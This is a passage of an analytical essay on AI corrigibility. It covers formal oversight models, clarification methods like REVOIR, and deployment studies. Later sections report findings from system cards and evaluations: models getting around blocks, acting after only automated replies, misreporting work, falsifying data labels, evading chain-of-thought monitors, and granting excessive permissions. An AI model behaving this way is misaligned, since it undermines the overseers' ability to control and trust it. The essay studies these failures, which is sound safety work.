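Nayebi's first theorem covers one round of the game. If the assistant has exactly the five terms above, with weights far enough apart, every optimal policy waits for the human and sends only true messages. The proof also assumes that some true message always brings the low-impact penalty to zero. The theorem doesn't require the assistant to send any message.

The second theorem allows for errors, since a real system would have to learn the terms from data. It bounds the probability of a lie by

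(ε₁ + 4ε₂)/Δ, where Δ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Here ε₁ is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one, and ε₂ is the error in its learned utility. Δ is 3 with the example weights, so if ε₁ + 4ε₂ is 0.03, the assistant lies at most 1% of the time. The theorem gives similar bounds for acting without approval and for high-impact behaviour, but it doesn't count withholding a fact as a failure.

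The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but in the theorem ε₂ is the *largest* error in any possible situation, which is much harder to keep small. If the learned truthfulness term accepts a lie in just one situation, the total there is wrong by 8. The bound is then at least 4 × 8/3, which is more than 10 and so doesn't limit a probability at all. An assistant that looks for high utility also has a reason to find that situation.

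A third theorem extends the result to many rounds. The assistant multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor, γ, for each round of delay. Each safety margin, including Δ, must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights and Bα₅. With the example weights, M is 20, so at γ = 0.9 the margins would have to exceed 360, but they are between 1 and 3.

Nayebi writes that designers can meet this condition by adjusting the weights if γ is low enough (below 1/3 at most), and by capping rewards otherwise. The 1/3 limit seems too high. The margin for low impact is always smaller than α₄ and M is always larger than 4α₄, so adjusting the weights can work only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with a discount factor that low would give little weight to anything after the current round.

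Nayebi also proves that the human does at least as well on average as if she had switched the assistant off at once. For this guarantee to hold, she must be vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, but she doesn't need much information. Suppose she knows only that the folder is 90% likely to be disposable, while the assistant has a note that shows for certain whether it is. On the original scale, allowing the deletion is worth 5 to her, which is more than 0, so the guarantee holds. If she had seen the note, her decision would have been worth 9.

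### When to ask

*The Oversight Game* focuses on the decision to involve a human and leaves out messages. A trained agent proposes an action at every step, and its policy for doing so stays fixed. A control layer around the agent then chooses "play" or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses "trust" or "oversee". The proposed action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human oversees. In that case, an oversight process controlled by the human can keep the action, replace it or shut the system down. The model gives the human no way to overrule an agent that plays, in order to isolate the agent's own reasons for deferring.

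In the main version of the game, both players receive the same reward at each step:

R = −λ (if the action carried out is unsafe) − *c*₁ (if the agent asks) − *c*₂ (if the human oversees)

For the folder, let λ be 40 and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be 0.5 each, so that together they equal the 1 that a question subtracted in the file-clearing example. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the human needs the folder, and oversight always prevents a wrong deletion, the expected rewards are:

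| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −4 | −4.5 |
| Agent asks | −4.5 | −1 |

Asking combined with overseeing is best here, and it remains best whenever the chance that she needs the folder is above 2.5%, the same threshold as before. The agent loses a little by asking, so its decision to ask comes from the penalty for unsafe actions.

The table also shows that the players could settle on −4 when −1 was available. If the human trusts, the agent does better to play, and if the agent plays, the human does better to trust, so neither gains by changing alone. *The Oversight Game* proves that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is one that uses the least oversight and from which neither player gains by switching to another safe policy. Its results on learning guarantee only that the players will approach some pair of policies from which neither gains much by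 changing alone, and that could be the worse pair.

### More autonomy without harm to the human

The main theorem gives two conditions under which an agent that prefers playing to asking at some step does not harm the human by playing.

The game must be a Markov potential game. This means that when one player alone changes its policy, a single function, Φ, changes by the same amount as that player's expected total reward. For example, if the agent alone changes its policy and its expected total reward rises by 3, Φ also rises by 3. The human's expected total reward is Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's policy.

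The other condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that this remainder doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. If the switch doesn't lower the agent's total, it doesn't lower Φ. Since the remainder doesn't fall either, the human's total can't fall.

When both players have the same reward, the two conditions hold automatically, and the theorem reduces to the claim that what is good for the agent is good for the human. The theorem is more informative when the rewards differ, but the ask-burden assumption excludes a human who benefits directly from being asked more often. An overseer could easily benefit in this way, by learning from the agent's questions what it is unsure about. The assumption treats a question purely as a burden, whereas Christiano also sees it as a way for the overseer to stay informed.

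The guarantee weakens gradually if the conditions don't quite hold. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent plays. At γ = 0.99 this is 400κ, so even small differences could allow considerable harm.

### The experiments

*The Oversight Game* first tests the idea in a simulated world of 10 by 12 squares. An agent learned an efficient route to a goal, and the experimenters then put lava in three places along it. They set λ to 50, the penalties for asking and overseeing to 0.1 each, and the penalty for each step to 0.05. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so oversight only replaced the proposed step with a random safe one. Over 5,000 rounds of training, the rate of unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent still reached its goal. The two players also reduced their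 use of asking and overseeing from about 50% of steps to 28.2%.

The larger experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email, payment services or a smart lock. In one, the user writes "Place my first trade on Binance" without giving an amount or saying whether to buy or sell. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human. They trained on 114 scenarios, and the experimenters tested them on the other 30, with these averages over ten runs:

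| | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The average reward on the test scenarios rose from around −20 to 8.4. This is good evidence that two models can learn to coordinate without communicating, and that in practice they can avoid the worse outcome in the folder table. It is weaker evidence about people, because a language model played the human, and real overseers get tired or miss requests.

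At each step, the agent output only "PLAY" or "ASK". In the trading scenario, it never had to work out that the amount was missing or phrase a question about it. If it asked and the other model oversaw, the simulation moved to a safe state. *The Oversight Game* aims to answer when oversight should happen and leaves the quality of oversight to other research. It therefore derives the timing of a request but assumes the request's content and the reply's usefulness.

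The failed backup doesn't fit the game very well, because "ask" carries no information and so the agent can't use it to report anything. Designers could list "finish without mentioning a failed backup" among the unsafe actions, and the agent would then learn to ask before finishing, but they would have to think of backups beforehand.

### Whether a definition only moves the difficulty

Critics can object to both proposals that "truthful" and "ask" are easier to name in a utility function than to define, and that an agent maximising the function will satisfy the definition rather than the intention behind it. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had similar doubts about penalties for deception.

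For truthfulness, the objection is strong because broader definitions are harder to apply. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception in AI agents that use tools, counts concealment and equivocation as deception, along with false statements. Silence is concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact was material, and the response would leave the user with a false understanding. Writing "folder deleted, all done" while knowing about the backup would probably count as concealment. A definition by Ward and colleagues, restated in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), also covers true statements and strategic omissions. It requires that one agent intentionally causes another's decision, and that the other holds a false belief that the first does not share.

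Either definition would cover the half-truth about the folder. But a utility term based on either would have to measure what the agent knew or intended and what the overseer believed. Finding out what an agent knows is the problem of informed oversight. Nayebi's term avoids this problem because it depends only on whether sentences are true, so it misses omissions.

*Trilemma* (2026) provides some evidence that this gap matters. It tested 100 language-model agents that had to explain themselves while keeping the real reason confidential. Thirty made false claims, and another 34 misdirected people, which the paper counts separately. With an added paragraph asking for honesty, the numbers were 28 and 38, a difference no larger than chance. This doesn't test Nayebi's design, because an instruction is not a utility term, but it suggests that an agent under pressure can mislead people about as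 often without false claims as with them.

Nayebi replies that separate terms move the risk to where people can check for it. When a system learns from a single overall score, a tester who catches it lying can't easily tell whether the score counted the lie as true or penalized it less than it rewarded helpfulness. If truthfulness has its own term, the tester can run that term on labelled messages and count its mistakes. Testers can also check a separate ask action, since the rates of 99.4% and 3.9% show directly where the agent asks and where it doesn't.

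This is a good reply, and the failed backup supports it. Before anyone builds the system, a reader can see from the definition of U₃ that silence earns +1. The same gap in a single learned score might go unnoticed for a long time. But testing a term measures only how well it matches its definition. Testers would learn nothing about omissions from a perfect score for U₃ unless they had thought to check for them.

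The practical tests are also less developed than the theory. For truthfulness, Nayebi suggests checking facts against retrieved documents and using probes like TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt language models to repeat common misconceptions. But U₃ concerns the agent's immediate surroundings, and a model that knows many facts may still misreport a backup. Nayebi adds that such probes work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and that agents working with tools for hours will need richer data. In the July 2025 abstract, Nayebi called the framework the first "implementable" one for corrigibility. Since November, Nayebi has called it the first complete formal solution, but says in the workshop version that it is not a turnkey solution for current language models.

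The hard part of deciding when to ask is now identifying the unsafe actions. The experimenters marked the risky steps in every scenario and gave each a probability and severity of harm. The results on the 30 test scenarios show that the models could recognise new risky steps of the same general kind. On a real computer nobody has marked the risky steps, so the agent would have to judge for itself whether deleting a folder is risky.

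Designers could still add a sixth term that rewards the agent for reporting any fault on a fixed list. The failed backup would be an obvious entry, and testers could easily check whether the agent reported it. The overseer would also want to hear about faults that nobody thought to list. To report those, the agent would have to predict what she wants to know, as Arthur does with Hugh.

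## Language models trained to ask, report and explain

Nobody has a formula for which faults an overseer would want to hear about. Language models learn such judgements from examples, in training that rewards some answers and penalises others. Christiano and Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether a system can learn corrigibility this way well enough for people to rely on it.

### Learning corrigibility or specifying it

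Christiano hopes to build agents that learn how to reason from people who supervise each step, and that pick up corrigibility along with other useful habits of thought. In 2017 he didn't expect anyone to find a specification of corrigibility that was both simple and useful as an algorithm, and he didn't think anyone needed one. He gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems, even if nobody builds systems from it.

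His best argument is that corrigibility depends mainly on predicting what an overseer would object to, and smarter agents predict more accurately. If people soon build systems that predict well enough to be corrigible, their far more intelligent successors should have the same ability. He also expects people to see a great deal of evidence about this long in advance.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which Christiano assumed Yudkowsky had written, describes an agent that shares its programmers' view of it as unfinished and possibly faulty. It might calculate that an action has enormous utility and still check with people first, because the calculation could be wrong in a way it can't detect. This attitude may have a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. If so, aliens building a corrigible AI would need the same principle, and so would an AI building another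 AI.

A simple core principle might make corrigibility easy to learn, but Arbital warns against relying on a trained version unless people can also write the principle down formally and check it. A model might seem corrigible while it is less capable than humans, then develop extreme behaviour when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. This would be hard to test for beforehand, since the tests would have to take place while the model was still less capable. Arbital would therefore include many specific safeguards, such as a suspend button that the agent has no incentive to remove, and keep the general attitude as a second line of defence.

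Christiano replied that this describes an agent that consults a principle and could later reinterpret it. He expected training to influence how the agent reasons. He also suspected the disagreement was smaller than it looked, because corrigibility embedded throughout an agent's reasoning might amount to the many particular principles Yudkowsky wants.

Later writing has pushed the two positions further apart. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because the kind of thinking that solves a hard technical problem also finds ways around a programmer's constraints. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more hopeful. It compares language models to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough for real use, even on images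 unlike those in their training. The essay suggests that a language model with strange motives might likewise behave safely in new situations, but it still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power.

No test of a present model can refute a warning about much more intelligent ones, but each new model is somewhat more capable than the last, so people can at least check whether trained habits persist through small increases in capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows such a comparison between GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trains its models on many worked examples of how to apply the Model Spec, its written rules for their behaviour.

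OpenAI built two of its tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra could not have been trained on them. In one, a second model had just blocked a command from the agent. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the agent met a barrier such as an access error. Sol looked for another way to take the forbidden action in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Astra, the more capable model, was also more obedient, as Christiano's argument predicts. However, the difference in capability between the two models is small, and most situations in the second test had low stakes.

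### REVOIR

A language model can also ask at sensible moments without special training, if a program makes it carry out the calculation from the file-clearing example. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, call their version REVOIR. They treat a conversation as an assistance game in which the agent can ask or act, and the user can answer and sometimes correct the agent afterwards. At each turn, REVOIR does the following:

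1. It forms a belief about the user's intent. The language model proposes a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
2. It estimates the value of acting. The model proposes one or more actions and scores them against every possible intent, giving more weight to the likelier ones. If the user can correct the agent, REVOIR adds what it expects to gain from acting again after a correction.
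3. It estimates the value of asking. The model proposes several questions and imagines how users with different intents would answer them. After each imagined answer, it updates its belief and recalculates the value of acting.
4. It chooses the more valuable option.

The rule for the last step is to ask if

E[value of acting after the answer] − C(question) − C(answer) > value of acting now

where C is the burden on the user of reading or writing a message. The user can set this burden. In one of the tests, a message counted as free up to a word limit, and the penalty then rose to 1 at twice that limit, on a scale where a perfect answer was also worth 1.

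With the original folder payoffs, REVOIR would ask. If deleted folders instead go to a recycle bin, the overseer can restore a needed one, and deleting it by mistake has a payoff of −2. Deleting without asking then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, so the agent no longer asks.

This assumes the overseer always notices when a needed folder disappears. If she notices with probability *n*, deleting immediately is worth 5 + 3.8*n*, so asking is better whenever *n* is below about 0.79. An agent that acts first and relies on corrections therefore needs its overseer to find out about its mistakes, which may happen only if the agent reports them.

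Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 2,000 ambiguous questions, with another language model playing the user. They compared it with methods that ask whichever question would reduce uncertainty most. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini where the agent's first answer was final, those methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Such methods can favour questions whose answers don't affect the task, such as who created a folder.

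They then let the user correct a wrong answer. In a comparison using a smaller model, REVOIR asked fewer questions than it had without corrections, while every other method asked more. REVOIR's questions and the user's corrections together totalled less than its questions alone had before. REVOIR also had the best balance of correctness and effort at most of the trade-off rates they tried. It came second when clarification was free, which is unsurprising for a method designed to limit questions.

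In the second task, household planning, an agent in a text simulation prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. REVOIR, which had seen examples of other users' preferences, satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56.0% for new ones. An earlier policy fine-tuned for this task reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR did better even though it had to ask all its questions before cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way.

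REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about six percentage points. Better timing can't explain this lead, because that policy asked at every opportunity, so at least part of the lead must come from making better use of the answers. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as the policy of always asking, which used eleven times as many questions.

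Ordinary reasoning models behaved differently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and let it decide when to ask. Above the "low" setting it asked very little, and its answers didn't become consistently more correct. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The models seem to use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to one interpretation of the question, without considering whether that interpretation is right. They resemble Christiano's example of an agent that treats its best guess about the user's values as settled.

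REVOIR asks a clarifying question when it expects the answer to improve the outcome, under the same kind of conditions as in the file-clearing example. The language model has to invent the possible intents, and if none of its guesses is close to what the user means, REVOIR may calculate that asking has little value. It also plans only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. The evidence comes from simulated users, although human checkers agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the method reasonably robust when its model of the user was wrong, and they call tests with real people an important next step.

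### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real-world use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

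Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stopped. The most common were:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

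About 59% of the stops were for choices, vague requests or approval. These concern what the user wants, so they count as clarification in the sense used here. Another 33% were for information or access that the agent lacked, which is closer to asking for a tool.

These figures are compatible with the finding about reasoning effort, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made a model think harder about the same questions, whereas Anthropic compared harder tasks with easier ones. Anthropic takes its result as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect the numbers. The data end in early 2026, so they don't cover more recent models. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the behaviour comes at least partly from that training. The study doesn't show how often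 a question changed what Claude went on to do, which would be the best evidence that the questions were worth asking.

The agent's own questions matter more when users approve fewer of its actions in advance. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action themselves in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise a fast agent, but it depends on the user noticing the problem.

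Developers can also tell a model when to ask. OpenAI gives Astra a confirmation policy, which tells it to get the user's approval before actions such as making purchases or sending some messages. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where every task had a safe solution. The table gives the share of tests that ended in an unintended outcome.

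| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unintended outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The instructions had a large effect on Sol and a small one on Astra, which OpenAI had trained to take care with consequential actions. Listing when a model should ask works well for purchases, because developers know in advance that users want to approve them, but it helps less in cases nobody foresaw.

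Asking also does little good if the agent doesn't wait for an answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where it could reach targets outside its task. Astra often asked the user for permission for certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, it noted in its written reasoning that the messages were automated. The formal models rule this out because their agents ask only to learn something that could change what they do, whereas a trained model can learn to ask without having that reason.

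### Reporting faults and failures

Astra's predecessor, Sol, also omitted or misstated things in its reports more often. OpenAI gave both models coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty and counted final messages that misrepresented the work, for example by claiming to have run a check that the model never ran. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol did this four times as often as Astra. In another test, the models had to do tasks that normally require a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it normally gives its models to discourage such behaviour, so the improvement probably comes from training.

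The search test closely resembles the failed backup, since in both cases something has broken and no one asks about it. But a missing search tool affects the answer the user asked for, so mentioning it is part of doing the task honestly. A model could score perfectly on the search test and still never mention a fault outside its task, such as the failed backup.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for cases where Astra misrepresented, left out or concealed things that users or developers would think important. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 runs for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or held back a correction. This failure is rare, but it is serious because direct questions are an overseer's main way to learn what an agent has not volunteered.

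Apollo doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It had only three days for testing, and at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 50.6% of samples. A model that suspects a test may report its faults more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

Ordinary ratings can discourage a model from admitting its own mistakes, as in the earlier backup example. An agent that had caused the failure got a rating of 0.8 if it kept quiet and 0.5 if it reported the failure. Suppose the overseer later discovers a concealed failure with probability *d* and lowers the rating to 0.1. The expected rating for keeping quiet is then 0.8 − 0.7*d*, so the agent does better to report the failure only if *d* is above about 0.43, and few overseers check that thoroughly.

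Trainers could change this by rating the report separately from the work. OpenAI mentions "confessions", in which a model describes its own conduct separately from its answer, among the methods that could help people monitor its models. Suppose trainers rate the disk-clearing as before, then ask the agent for a confession and score it 1 if it seems true and 0 if they find that it is false. The confession never affects the rating for the work. If trainers catch a lie with probability *d*, a true confession earns 1 and a false one earns 1 − *d* on average, so honesty scores higher even if they catch only one lie in a hundred.

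This would be an added behaviour, but unlike the bonus of +2 for each reported fault, it gives the agent no reason to cause faults in order to report them. The agent earns the same for a true account that lists no faults as for one that lists ten. If the trainers can't detect false accounts at all, the agent also earns the same for lying as for honesty, and the problem of informed oversight returns. The overseer also has to ask for the account and read it. If she uses what she learns to restrict the agent, an agent that looks beyond its ratings again has something to lose by telling her.

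### How much written reasoning reveals

Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer, or a second model working for her, can read it for plans that the agent doesn't mention in its answer. This works only if the text reflects the computation behind the answer and isn't just a plausible explanation. The direct translator's reports in ARC's vault would meet this condition.

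OpenAI measures this by having one model do a task and a second, the monitor, answer a question about what the first model did. The question may be whether a hint influenced the answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated. The monitor sees only the written reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything. Its score is the share of true cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

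OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Astra's reasoning revealed less on average than Sol's at most reasoning lengths. Much of the gap came from short reasoning that left out evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes Astra wrote almost no reasoning. The gap mostly closed when Astra's reasoning was long.

The gap didn't close in a few tests. In one, the patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers in that test still acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. An overseer would therefore have thought Astra less honest than Sol from the reasoning alone, but more honest from the answers alone. In coding tasks designed to be impossible, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary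 code cleanup, while Sol more plainly called it a way to bypass the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this wording was necessarily deliberate.

Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol. This was partly a real gain, because Astra's answers were more open about what had influenced them. But in one test, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation. Monitors with access to everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

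OpenAI also tested how well models can control their reasoning on request. It gave them ordinary exam questions with an added instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid certain words. This ability is undesirable because a model that has it could also write its reasoning to mislead a reader. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its reasoning described sunlight falling on a wooden desk, and it then gave the correct answer.

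That question tested simple recall, which needs little reasoning. But Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and so without leaving a record of its plan. Results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

When OpenAI told Astra to carry out a forbidden side task and hide it, Astra sometimes escaped detection, mainly by monitors that read only its reasoning. A strict monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of these attempts. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks that require little written reasoning. OpenAI also says that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.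 However, Astra sometimes tried to avoid monitoring just because it knew about the monitor, which Sol did not do.

The loss of readable reasoning makes it harder to judge the improvement in behaviour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models and had a monitor flag misconduct. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user wanted an hourly helper to look after failing code checks. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. The monitor judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning, so some of the drop from 73 to 34 could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, which is large and consistent with the tests of actual actions.

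This bears on both sides of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Astra follows restrictions better than a less capable model did, but OpenAI found that its control over its reasoning also grew during reinforcement learning, which nobody had asked for and which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and it is still looking for the cause. Yudkowsky warned of a sudden change in behaviour at much higher intelligence, which these findings don't show. But his objection that people can't test trained corrigibility thoroughly enough becomes stronger if each new model is harder to read.

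Christiano's plan depends on people supervising steps of reasoning, so those steps must stay readable. Future designs may make this harder. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries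 over to new situations.
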